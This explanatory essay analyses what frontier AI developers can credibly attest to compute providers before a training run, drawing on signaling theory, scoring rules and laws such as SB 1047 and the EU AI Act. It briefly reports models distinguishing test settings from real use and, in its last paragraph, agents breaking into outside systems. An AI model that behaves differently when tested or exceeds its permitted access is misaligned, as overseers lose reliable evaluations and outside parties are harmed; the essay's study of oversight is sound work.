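# What an AI developer can meaningfully attest before a frontier model is trained

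## What exists before training, and what a developer can say about it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, such as the latest in Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT or Google's Gemini series. To make one, a developer runs a large cluster of chips continuously for weeks or months, which is called the training run. A compute provider supplies the chips and data centres, either to a customer or to its own laboratory. Since the provider has to set the cluster aside before the run begins, it can first ask the developer for assurances about how large the run will be, how well the developer guards its code, which tests it will carry out and what it expects the model to be able to do.

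An attestation is a formal claim, commitment or prediction by a developer that another party relies on. (Hardware attestation, by contrast, is a chip's cryptographic proof of its own state and software.) Attestations before training are awkward because their main subject, the model, does not exist yet, so nobody can test it. The provider can still ask about the company and its plans.

### From trial runs to release

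The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides development into six stages: collecting and cleaning data, pretraining, post-training, building the model into a product, release, and monitoring after release. The stages overlap in practice, and different developers sometimes carry out different stages. Two other steps, small trial runs and the contract for the cluster, come before pretraining and also matter for attestation.

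In trial runs, researchers train a series of much smaller models, vary the design or the data, and keep what works. They use the results to fit scaling laws, which are formulas that relate a model's error or test scores to compute, model size or data. They then extrapolate to the large model. An inspector at this point could examine the small models, their scores and the extrapolation. Much of the training data also exists by then. Developers filter out duplicates and harmful content, and sometimes dangerous knowledge, so it is possible in principle to check whether a developer has removed certain material before the run starts.

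A developer may commit to buying compute years before it can describe the models it will train. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, reports from Anthropic's prospectus that the company has committed at least about $121.3 billion to Google between April 2026 and July 2033, and at least $110 billion to Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, both "regardless of actual usage". Contracts of that length will outlast many models, and some of the capacity will presumably go to serving users. A provider could therefore ask for attestations at signing or later, when the developer assigns part of the capacity to a particular run. At signing, the developer can describe itself, but it can hardly describe a model it will train in 2030. It can describe the run at the later date, but by then the provider has already sold the capacity, so a provider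 that wants a statement before each run would do well to require it in the original contract.

When a training run gets its chips, the developer already has staff, written policies, security controls, training code and most of its training data, along with its earlier models and the small trial models. The new model is at most a file of random numbers, unless the developer is building it by training an existing model further, in which case the existing model can be tested.

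Pretraining, which teaches the model to predict text, then takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. As it proceeds, the developer saves copies of the unfinished model and tracks its pretraining loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen. The amount of arithmetic also mounts up. Training compute is the total number of operations that go into training a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), and a rough figure comes from a simple product:

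training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of the peak achieved × seconds of running time

A cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, performs about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days if the chips run at 40% of that peak. At 20%, the total is half as large, even though the customer has booked the same cluster.

Post-training teaches the resulting base model to do tasks and behave as its developer wants. It includes reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Developers typically alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used. A provider that asks for a statement about only the large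 pretraining run therefore misses a growing share of what makes the model capable, and a developer with several suppliers could do the later work on another supplier's chips.

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Developers can evaluate the copies saved during training, but the results may not reflect how the product will behave, since the model is only partly trained and the product will also have tools, web access and filters. The same experts describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that results before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world, and say that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use. At release the developer usually publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. By then its staff may have been using the model for some time, and outsiders know especially little about that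 period.

### Facts, promises and forecasts

Anything a developer can say on the day the run begins is a statement of present fact, a promise or a forecast. A statement of present fact, such as "these controls operate", is true or false when the developer makes it, and somebody with enough access could check it the same day. When the developer makes a promise, such as "we will run these tests", others can check at the outset only whether it has the means and the intention to keep it, and whether it does so depends on its later conduct. A forecast, such as "the model will stay below this threshold", is about an outcome the developer can't simply decide, so it can be wrong even if everyone involved was honest and careful.

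The threshold in that example is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's safety framework requires stronger safeguards. One such level is the ability to give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon. A safety framework is a published policy on which capabilities the developer treats as dangerous, how it tests for them and what it does when they appear. Most leading developers have one, and twelve companies published or updated theirs in 2025.

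The table sorts the usual subjects of an attestation by type. The statements are invented but resemble ones a provider might receive.

| Subject | Present fact | Promise | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | "We have reserved 100,000 chips for 90 days." | "We will tell you if the run outgrows our declaration." | "The run will use about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP." |
| Safety framework | "This version is in force, and these people are responsible for it." | "We will apply it to the new model." | "Its safeguards will be enough for the new model." |
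| Security | "These controls operate today." | "We will keep them running until the end of training." | "They will stop a well-funded thief." |
| Evaluations | "We have a written test plan and the staff to carry it out." | "We will run these tests before release." | "The tests will reveal a dangerous ability if there is one." |
| Capability | "Our last model scored below the threshold." | "We will add safeguards if the new model crosses it." | "The new model will stay below it." |

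Mostly, security claims are facts, planned evaluations are promises and capability claims are forecasts. Framework claims can be any of the three, and a single sentence can combine them. The present-tense sentence "We are developing this model in line with our safety framework" contains a fact (the framework exists), a promise (the company will keep following it) and, for a reader who is reassured by it, a forecast (the framework will prove adequate). "Our model weights are secure" combines a fact and a guess. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who copies them has the model. The developer can state as fact that it limits who can reach them, as part of its security posture (the physical, personnel and technical protections now in place), but it can only guess that no attacker will get past those limits. A provider that accepts such sentences without separating these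 parts will later find it hard to say whether they were true.

Splitting these claims helps, and so does replacing a prediction with a promise or a statement of present fact. A developer that cannot know whether its model will cross a threshold can still promise to notify the provider within a set number of days if it does. It can also state that its staff have made a forecast using a written method, and deposit a dated copy. Neither step makes the forecast more accurate, but the dated copy stops the developer from revising its expectations once the results are in.

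Another weakness of forecasts about thresholds is that the developer usually produces the result the provider would check them against. That result is also not always a clear yes or no. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. It is not obvious whether such a finding would contradict a forecast that the model will stay below the threshold, so the parties would have to agree in advance which findings count as a crossing.

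### Why a compute provider might ask

The first proposals for providers to question their customers were about identity. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government require companies that rent out large amounts of computing power to establish who their customers are, as banks must. They argued that a cloud company can cut off access at any time, whereas a seller cannot recall a chip after export. A cloud company also already knows how much each customer uses, because it bills by the chip-hour.

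A year later, *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) widened this into four roles. As a securer, the provider protects the data centre and helps to protect customers' models and data from theft. As a record keeper, it keeps high-level records of who used how much computing power, which investigators can consult after an incident. As a verifier, it checks customers' identities, their activities and some broad properties of their AI systems. As an enforcer, it restricts or withdraws access when a customer breaks the rules. The roles are modelled on those of an airline, which keeps passenger records, checks identities and refuses boarding in certain cases. Providers already do much of the securing and record keeping for business reasons, but verification and enforcement are mostly proposals.

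A record keeper would only have to file the developer's attestations. A verifier would need something to compare them with, and an enforcer would need them to be specific enough to recognise a breach. For the securer, they would cover the part of security that the developer controls, since strong protection of the building is of little use if the developer's staff are careless with passwords.

The best reason to ask, though, is that the provider can see little of what a customer is doing. Heim and colleagues judge that a provider could probably tell, largely from information it already has, whether a customer is training a large model and how much compute the training uses. Without direct access to the customer's code and data, it cannot establish what data went into the model or whether the developer ran a particular evaluation. These are the details on which it most needs the developer's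 word and is least able to check it. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing" services will one day let customers prove such details without exposing the data. They also warn that self-reporting by AI companies may be unreliable, because the incentives to obscure results are growing. Some providers may also have legal reasons to ask, where a law requires them or their customers to report large runs.

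### When the provider has a stake in the answer

All of this assumes that the provider is independent of the developer and has nothing to gain or lose from its answers. Few of the large arrangements of 2026 fit that assumption. Perhaps the closest is Anthropic's six-year contract with a new company named Volta, described in *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup* (Stanciuc, 2026). But a startup with a $10 billion customer would struggle to turn that customer away, regardless of who owns the startup. Larger providers are only partly protected from this pressure. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports from Microsoft's quarterly filing that OpenAI brought the company $10 billion in the quarter to September 30, 2026, about 11% of its revenue.

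The provider is often also an investor in the developer. At Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026, Amazon held 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, worth about $161 billion and $147 billion at the offer price. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI was roughly 27% under an agreement of October 2025, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft and OpenAI Announce Revised Alliance, Loosening Exclusive Ties* (2026), and Amazon has since agreed to invest in OpenAI too. If such a provider holds up a training run, it may lose rent and its stake may lose value. It also forgoes substantial fees on sales of the delayed model. Lichtenberg puts sales through the cloud companies' marketplaces at about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

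However, a shareholder arguably has more reason than a mere landlord to want truthful answers about security, because it loses money if thieves steal a model or a dangerous release ruins the company. This argument applies to harms that would lower the share price, but it is much weaker for harms that fall on the public and never reach the developer's accounts. Amazon and Google also have a large financial interest in Anthropic but, apart from their contracts, little formal means of directing it. Their stock carries no vote, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of that class as primarily "strategic business partners".

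Rivalry between a developer and its compute providers creates the opposite problem. Amazon and Google sell their own models, Nova and Gemini, against Claude. Anthropic writes in its prospectus that its cloud partners "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and warns that they may learn things about its operations that help their competing products. The conflict is starker with SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) notes. Anthropic has committed $120.5 billion to renting SpaceX's capacity, according to ServerNews' *Anthropic арендовала у Microsoft ИИ-мощности ещё на $4,3 млрд* (2026), a Russian trade report. An honest and detailed attestation about the size and expected abilities of the next Claude would be useful to xAI. Anthropic would have good commercial reasons to keep it vague, and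 might reasonably suspect that a demand for more detail, or a refusal to start the run, had little to do with safety. Sending the sensitive parts to an independent auditor would ease this, but the provider would then have to rely on the auditor's word.

When the provider and developer are one company, as with Google and Gemini or SpaceX and xAI, an attestation only passes between departments. The checkers are not independent, because the same executives can overrule both sides, and there is no outside customer to cut off. But the company can give its data-centre staff access to the code, data and test records that an outside provider cannot see. Heim and colleagues insist that a company should not escape oversight by labelling its computing "internal", and Egan and Heim had already suggested that large technology firms might keep the same records on themselves. Someone outside the company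 would probably have to receive an internal attestation for it to bind anyone.

Public documents do not always make clear which of these arrangements applies. In *Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared Anthropic's amended prospectus with its partners' 2026 filings and counted eighteen supply, investment and hosting ties, only four of which are named in both the prospectus and the partner's filings. The prospectus does not mention Akamai, to which Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion. Before asking for capability forecasts, a provider could therefore ask the developer who else supplies its computing power and who owns part of the company. Both are present facts that can be checked against contracts and share registers.

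## What theory says about statements that cannot yet be checked

A provider can use contracts and share registers to check who supplies and owns a developer, but it cannot yet check whether the developer will keep a promise or whether its forecast will come true. The provider can still learn from such a statement immediately if trustworthy developers are more likely to make it than untrustworthy ones.

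### Information as a change in belief

A statement carries information if it changes how likely a listener thinks something is. Suppose a provider thinks there is a 60% chance that a developer will test its next model seriously, and the developer then files a test plan. Suppose also that serious developers file such a plan 90% of the time, and that careless ones, who know that a plan looks good, file one 60% of the time. (The numbers in this and the later examples about developers are only illustrative.) Out of 100 developers like this one, 60 would be serious and 54 of those would file, while 40 would be careless and 24 of those would file. Serious developers would therefore file 54 of the 78 plans, so seeing a plan should raise the provider's estimate from 60% to about 69%.

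A shorter route to the same answer uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the statement if the developer is serious divided by its probability if the developer is careless. Here it is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, then gives:

odds after the statement = odds before the statement × likelihood ratio

The odds start at 60 to 40, or 1.5, and rise to 2.25, which is again about 69%.

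Now suppose the plan has to name an outside evaluator who will have access to the model and could contradict the developer in public. Serious developers still file 90% of the time, but careless ones now file only 10% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 9, which raises the odds that the developer is serious to 13.5 to 1, a probability of about 93%. Even if both plans list the same tests, the one naming an evaluator is better evidence because few careless developers are willing to file it.

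A missing plan is also evidence. Without the evaluator requirement, 6 serious developers and 16 careless ones file nothing, so not filing lowers the probability that a developer is serious from 60% to about 27%, a larger change than filing a plan produces. With the requirement, not filing lowers it to about 14%.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls a signal neutral if it is equally likely whatever the truth is, so it changes no listener's beliefs. If a provider makes every customer file a plan, filing becomes neutral, and listeners can distinguish developers only by what their plans contain.

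The percentages are the weak point. Nobody has measured how often careless frontier developers name outside evaluators, and there are too few such developers to measure it well. The 93% depends almost entirely on the assumption that careless developers file 10% of the time. If they can find a friendly evaluator and file 40% of the time, the result is only 77%. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews research on product quality, and one of its two main questions is whether certifiers report accurately and without bias. A provider would have to ask the same question about any evaluator named in a plan.

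### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk if making it doesn't in itself leave the speaker worse off, it doesn't bind the speaker, and the listener can't verify it. Such a statement can still carry some information. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard model, in which a better-informed sender sends a message to a receiver, who then chooses an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, where each side responds as well as it can to the other, the sender knows the exact value but in effect reports only a range that contains it.

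To see why, suppose a developer knows how risky its next model is on a scale from 0 to 10, and the provider considers every value equally likely. The provider will set conditions as strict as the risk it expects, but the developer wants them one point milder than its model's actual risk. The developer therefore won't keep reporting the exact number truthfully. At 6 it would report 5, the provider would learn to add a point, and the developer would then report 4. It will report truthfully if it can only choose between "low", meaning below 7, and "high", meaning above 7. The provider responds to each word with conditions at the middle of its range, which is 3.5 for "low" and 8.5 for "high". A developer whose risk is exactly 7 wants conditions at 6, which is equally far from both, so developers below 7 prefer to say "low" and those above 7 prefer to say "high".

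If the developer wanted conditions only 0.1 points milder, its messages could distinguish as many as seven ranges. If it wanted them 2.5 points milder or more, no message would carry any information. Crawford and Sobel found more generally that, under certain assumptions, talk is more informative when the two sides' interests are closer. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* lecture explains that full honesty is possible when interests coincide, and that talk is useless when one side's gain is the other's loss.

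The example works only because the developer doesn't want the mildest possible conditions. At a risk of 8 it would find conditions of 3.5 too lax, perhaps because it would bear part of the harm from an accident. A developer that only wants to start the run will say "low" at any level of risk, so the provider learns nothing from the statement. A developer can be more candid with a provider that has invested in it and also wants the run to go ahead, so the provider that learns the most may be the least inclined to act on it.

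Of the usual attestations, a forecast with no consequences is the closest to pure cheap talk, because even a badly wrong forecast doesn't prove that the developer was dishonest. A promise is also cheap talk if breaking it has no consequences, and so is a statement of present fact if the provider never sends anyone to check it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats lying without consequences and being unable to lie as the two ends of a continuum. Most real attestations fall between them, since a false statement may bring a legal penalty or at least embarrassment.

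### Signals that cost something

A statement that costs something to make can be more convincing, but only if it costs less for developers who make it truthfully. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) models this with employers who can't see how productive an applicant will be. In its example, one group of workers is worth 1 to the employer and another is worth 2. Education doesn't affect productivity, and an amount y costs the less productive workers y and the more productive workers y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y\* of education and 1 to everyone else.

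A less productive worker earns 1 without education and would net 2 − y\* with it, so he doesn't study if y\* is above 1. A more productive worker also earns 1 without education but would net 2 − y\*/2 with it, so he studies if y\* is below 2. For any y\* between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers study, and the employer's belief that educated workers are more productive is correct. If education cost both groups the same, both would make the same choice and a diploma would carry no information.

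An attestation that takes a week of a lawyer's time fails this condition, because a careless developer pays the same legal fee as a serious one. Giving an outside evaluator early access probably meets it, because a serious developer loses some staff time, while a careless one also risks a bad report. The example also suggests that a provider can ask for too much. Raising y\* from 1.1 to 1.9 puts a greater burden on the productive workers, even though the signal already separated the groups perfectly at 1.1. Similarly, demanding a 500-page test plan when 50 pages would be enough mostly burdens the developers who take the plan seriously.

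CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applied this thinking to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). The paper sorts costly signals into four kinds by when and whether the sender bears the cost. The third column of the table below gives the paper's examples, and the last column adapts them to a developer about to start a training run.

| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Example in AI | Version before a training run |
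|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | If it breaks its word | A public commitment to test models | Publish the test plan and the evaluator's name |
| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens later | Large investments in testing facilities | Build the test laboratory before the run |
| Installment costs | In the future | Accounting tools for chips in data centres | Agree to report compute use every month |
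| Reducible costs | At the start, but it can earn the money back | Investment in models that are easier to interpret | Buy test equipment that later models will also need |

Tying hands suits promises best and comes closest to meeting Spence's condition, since a developer that intends to keep its word expects little or no penalty. It works only if somebody would notice a breach and the developer would suffer for it. A test laboratory costs serious and careless developers the same to build, so it separates them only to the extent that the serious ones get more use out of it. A visitor can at least confirm that the laboratory already exists. Monthly reports supply new facts during the training run, but when the run begins the developer can only promise them.

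A developer's spending can also indicate what it expects. If a developer says its model will stay below a capability threshold but is paying for the safeguards required above it, the provider should probably give more weight to the spending. The inference isn't certain, because a cautious developer might buy the safeguards even if it thought the model was unlikely to cross the threshold.

A promise that is credible before training may not stay credible. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) use the same four kinds of signal to ask how the United States could convince rival states that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They describe a "power shift" problem, in which a loss that looks large today looks small once the AI exists. They also describe a "type shift" problem, in which the people in charge, or their aims, change after the signal.

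Both problems could arise on a smaller scale in a compute contract. A $50 million penalty for skipping a test might deter a developer in March but not in September, if the finished model could earn billions and a rival is about to release its own. The executive who signed the contract may also have left by then. Patell and Guest think costs that change the sender's later incentives are more promising than costs that only show its present intentions, though harder to put in place. They also discuss steps that make the promise difficult or impossible to break. A provider could try something similar by withholding the last weeks of computing time until the evaluator confirms that it has a copy of the model, although a developer with several suppliers might finish the work elsewhere.

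Reputation can partly replace costly signals. Spence wrote about job applicants because they enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for reliable signals, and he noted that signalling costs take the place of reputation. Frontier developers are few and return for every model, so their record on earlier promises may be worth more than any new signal. However, Spence's employer hires often enough to find out when its beliefs are wrong, while a provider sees only a handful of large runs, so its guesses about what careless developers do could stay wrong for years.

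### When silence is informative

Present facts allow a stronger inference, because a provider with enough access can check them. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) considers a seller who can keep quiet but can't get away with lying, since buyers can verify any statement after the sale. Suppose his boxes hold up to 100 apples and he knows how many are in each. If he says nothing about a box, buyers should conclude it is empty, because with three apples he could have said "at least three" and charged more. If he says "at least six", they should conclude there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven". Since buyers assume the worst consistent with his words, his best policy is to disclose the true number.

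Milgrom proved a similar result for a salesman with several pieces of data, whose buyer assumes that anything the salesman withholds is unfavourable. By this argument, if a provider asks whether an outside auditor has reviewed the developer's access controls in the past year and gets no answer, it should assume that none has. If the developer says that "at least 80%" of staff accounts have strong login protection, the provider should assume the figure is about 80%.

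The argument fails if the developer may have nothing to disclose. *Certification Design with Common Values* (2022) uses a 1985 model by the economist Ronald Dye in which only some sellers have information. Disclosure is partial because sellers with bad news can keep quiet and pass for sellers with no news. This matters most for forecasts, because a developer that offers no capability forecast may have a worrying one or may never have made one. The provider can narrow this down by first asking whether a written forecast exists, which is a question of present fact.

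Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the available data, and finds an equilibrium in which the salesman reports only the most favourable items. A developer with 200 internal test results and a provider with time to read ten are in much the same position. The provider would do better to choose the ten tests itself, before the developer has seen the results.

A developer may also have an innocent reason to withhold a fact, such as that the provider sells a competing model or that thieves could use the information, and then silence is weaker evidence of bad news. Real listeners are also often less suspicious than the theory assumes. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment with a simple disclosure game. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, but many receivers were not sceptical enough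 about what was missing unless they got repeated feedback. Providers would get little such feedback because they see few runs.

Some claims are too vague or too expensive to verify. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is hard to verify because it is unclear what "best" means. A claim of "industry-leading security" is vague in the same way. Grossman suggests that sellers instead offer a warranty on something buyers can observe. Buyers can tell when a car breaks down more easily than they can judge how well it is built, so a seller can guarantee against breakdowns instead of guaranteeing quality.

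The counterpart for security would be a commitment to compensate the provider, or to accept some other penalty, if a theft of the model is discovered. It is an imperfect substitute because in Grossman's model the chance of a breakdown depends only on the product's quality, whereas the chance of a theft also depends on who attacks, and the victim may never discover a successful theft. The idea works better for promises, such as a promise to run a test, because a missed test is easier to observe than a general lack of seriousness.

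### Scoring forecasts

Whether a forecast comes true doesn't show whether it was honest or careful, so a provider can ask for a probability and score it once the outcome is known. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If a developer gives a 20% chance that its model will cross a threshold, the developer scores (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if the model stays below it and (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if the model crosses it.

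This is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster expects the best score when it reports the probability it actually believes. A developer that believes 20% but reports p has an expected score of:

0.2 × (1 − p)² + 0.8 × p² = 0.16 + (p − 0.2)²

The expected score is lowest, at 0.16, when p is 0.2. Reporting a more reassuring 5% would raise it to 0.1825. Not every penalty favors honest reporting in this way. If the score were the absolute difference instead of its square, the same developer would do best by reporting 0%. Even a proper rule rewards honesty only if the score is what the developer cares about. If a forecast of 20% leads to a delay and one of 5% does not, adding 0.0225 to the expected Brier score is unlikely to deter the developer from reporting 5%.

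A single score is also weak evidence of whether the developer is well calibrated, meaning that events it calls 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. Suppose the developer says 20%, the provider suspects that the true chance is 40%, and the model stays below the threshold. The developer gave that outcome a probability of 80% and the provider gave it 60%, so the likelihood ratio in the developer's favour is only about 1.33. It would take eight such results in a row to exceed the ratio of 9 that the named evaluator produced at once. At two large runs a year, that would take four years, long enough for the developer to change its staff and methods.

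Even then, the eight results would not be independent, because once one model crosses a threshold, its successors usually will too. A provider would learn faster by asking for many forecasts about each run, such as the final pretraining loss and the scores on twenty benchmarks, though these forecasts may also all be wrong for the same reason.

A flat fine for wrong forecasts encourages developers to make vague ones. Suppose a developer expects its model to score 70 out of 100 on a test, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 5 points, and must pay $10 million if the result falls outside its stated range. A range of 65 to 75 has about a 32% chance of failing, so its expected cost is $3.2 million. Widening the range to 60 to 80 reduces the expected cost to about $0.5 million, and widening it to 50 to 90 reduces it to less than $1,000. The developer will choose the widest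 range the provider accepts, which is the least useful one.

A proper scoring rule for ranges penalizes width as well as misses, which gives the developer a reason to state the range it believes. For a range that should contain the result 90% of the time, one such rule sets the penalty at the width plus twenty times the distance by which the result falls outside. If the result is 70, a forecast of 65 to 75 gets a penalty of 10 points and a forecast of 60 to 80 gets 20. If the result is 78, the narrow range gets 70 points and the wide one still gets 20.

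A vague forecast about a capability threshold, such as "we cannot rule out that the model will cross it", is consistent with any result. The developer also usually runs the tests, so fining it for wrongly predicting that the model will stay below the threshold gives it an incentive not to find a crossing, and no scoring rule can remove that incentive.

### A test of checkability

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) defines verifiable claims as "falsifiable statements for which evidence and arguments can be brought to bear" on how likely they are to be true. The paper doesn't require mathematical proof, and it accepts that some claims can be verified with more certainty than others. It recommends ways to produce the evidence, including third-party audits, audit trails that record how developers built a system, and more precise measurement of computing power. It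 also acknowledges that some important claims can't be verified.

A claim can meet this definition and still be of little use to a provider if only the developer can see the evidence or if nobody agreed on when to look. For the claim to be checked later, it or the contract around it has to specify what a person could measure or inspect, on what date, what result both sides would accept as showing the claim false, and who will have access to the evidence. The table applies this test to some invented attestations.

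| Statement | Observable | Date | Standard of failure | Someone with access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Our security is industry-leading." | None | None | None | Nobody |
| "Every account that can reach the weights needs a hardware key today." | Login settings | Today | One account without a key | An auditor, if the contract admits one |
| "We will test the model thoroughly before release." | Test records | Release | None | The developer |
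| "The named evaluator will have the final model for 20 working days before release." | Days of access | Release | Fewer than 20 days | The evaluator |
| "The model will stay below the biology threshold." | Test results | None | Unclear if the tests are inconclusive | The developer |
| "The run will use at most 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP by June 30." | Training compute | June 30 | A higher total | The provider, for work on its own chips |

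Some of the failures are easy to fix. The biology forecast would pass if the parties named the test, set a deadline, agreed how to count an inconclusive result and let an outside evaluator run the test. The claim about industry-leading security would need replacing with statements about particular controls.

A claim can pass all four parts and still be uninformative. A developer that expects to use 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP could promise to stay below 10²⁸, but almost any developer could make that promise, whatever its plans. The promise's likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1. A provider has to consider whether a careless developer would have hesitated to make a statement, as well as whether the provider could later detect that the statement was false.

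## What laws and accords have asked developers to state before training

Governments have asked developers similar questions since 2023, though usually for their own use and not on behalf of chip suppliers. The two American measures that covered the period before training most extensively never took full effect. Of the rules now in force in the European Union and the American states, only the European ones require notice of a particular training run before it happens.

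### Two American attempts

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry. Companies that were developing powerful general-purpose models, or intended to, had to tell the federal government about current and planned training runs. They also had to describe the physical and digital security around the training process and the weights, and report the results of adversarial testing. An interim threshold limited these requirements to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ FLOP if the data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the location and computing power of each one.

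In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making this quarterly. A company would have had to notify the department of any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP that was under way or planned within six months, and answer the department's questions within 30 days. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, quotes the department's reason for asking about security, which was that hostile actors might disable or manipulate a model, and the government could not rely on one without knowing how well it would resist such attacks.

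A company that had reported once would also have had to confirm, in each of the next seven quarters, that it had no such run to declare. To hide a run in that period, it would have had to lie in writing to a federal agency rather than just stay silent. But President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before Commerce had issued a final rule, and the quarterly reports never began.

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, covered models that would take more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Before initial training, the developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down completely, and adopt a written safety and security protocol. It also had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol and send one to the state's attorney general. Most of these requirements concern facts that already exist when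 training starts. For example, an inspector could have asked to see the shutdown procedure work on the first day.

SB 1047 also came closer than the other texts to making compute providers question their customers. When a customer wanted enough computing power to train a covered model, the cluster's operator had to record the customer's identity and business purpose and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. The operator had to repeat the assessment before each such use, keep the records for seven years, and be able to shut down the customer's computing promptly. The bill did not require the operator to check whether the customer had a safety protocol or whether the protocol was any good. In Heim and colleagues' terms, the operator would have been a record keeper and potential enforcer, but hardly a verifier of anything except the customer's identity and intent.

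Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He thought it too broad and not properly based on risk, according to *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) by CCIA, a trade association of technology companies. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that the next round of state bills put more weight on transparency and less on liability. California's later law left out the duties on cluster operators.

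### The European notice

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Under the text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the condition is met or "it becomes known that it will be met". The European Commission's *Article 52* page shows that the 2026 amendments kept the two-week limit. With the notice, the developer can argue that its model should not be classified as posing systemic risk.

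A developer generally knows well in advance that a model will pass the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, because it has to reserve the chips. A run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP spread evenly over 90 days would pass it on about the third day, so the developer could hardly claim to have found out late. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, developers should therefore estimate training compute before a large pretraining run starts, and give notice if the estimate is above the threshold. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page describes them as the interpretation that will guide enforcement.

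For the same reason, the notice does little to distinguish careful frontier developers from careless ones, since both cross 10²⁵ FLOP. The experts who led drafting of the safety chapter in the EU's Code of Practice wrote it for about 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models might exceed the threshold within a few years. The notice is more useful as a dated record that a run is coming, and the deadline for a more demanding document is counted from it.

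The Code is a voluntary way to comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires a signatory to confirm its safety framework within four weeks of the notice and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. Suppose a developer learns on March 1 that a run starting on March 20 will exceed the threshold. It can give notice as late as March 15 and confirm the framework as late as April 12, more than three weeks into training. A compute provider that wants the framework before it hands over the cluster would have to set an earlier date in its contract.

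One required part of the framework that bears directly on a coming run is a set of trigger points for lighter evaluations during the model's life, with reasons for choosing them. The developer may define these points by measures such as time, training compute or stage of development. "We will test the model at every 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP" would qualify, and a developer that counts chip-hours could work out roughly when each test was due. The full risk assessment is required only before the model goes on the market and in certain later circumstances.

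The other is a forecast of when the developer will have a model above the highest risk tier any of its models has reached. Measure 1.1 of the Code requires this estimate for each risk that the developer divides into tiers. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the developer has to justify it and state its assumptions and uncertainties. This is unusually close to a scorable forecast. "A 30% chance by June and 70% by December" could be scored once both dates had passed, if the parties agreed what counted as reaching the tier. But the estimate concerns the developer's models in general, so a provider would still have to ask which training run the developer expected to cross the tier.

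Recital (d) of the chapter weakens all such statements. Under this recital, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, will treat information about future developments and business activities as "subject to change". This is reasonable, because developers change their plans and punishing every change would encourage them to state very little. The recital also means that a departure from a stated plan is not in itself evidence of a false statement. A provider could also allow changes, but require the developer to report each one, with its date and reason, before acting on it. The Code already requires something similar for the framework, since each update needs a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed.

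### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict market access and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers with systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties. On September 11, after OpenAI's agents had broken into outside systems, a Commission spokesman said it could even recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

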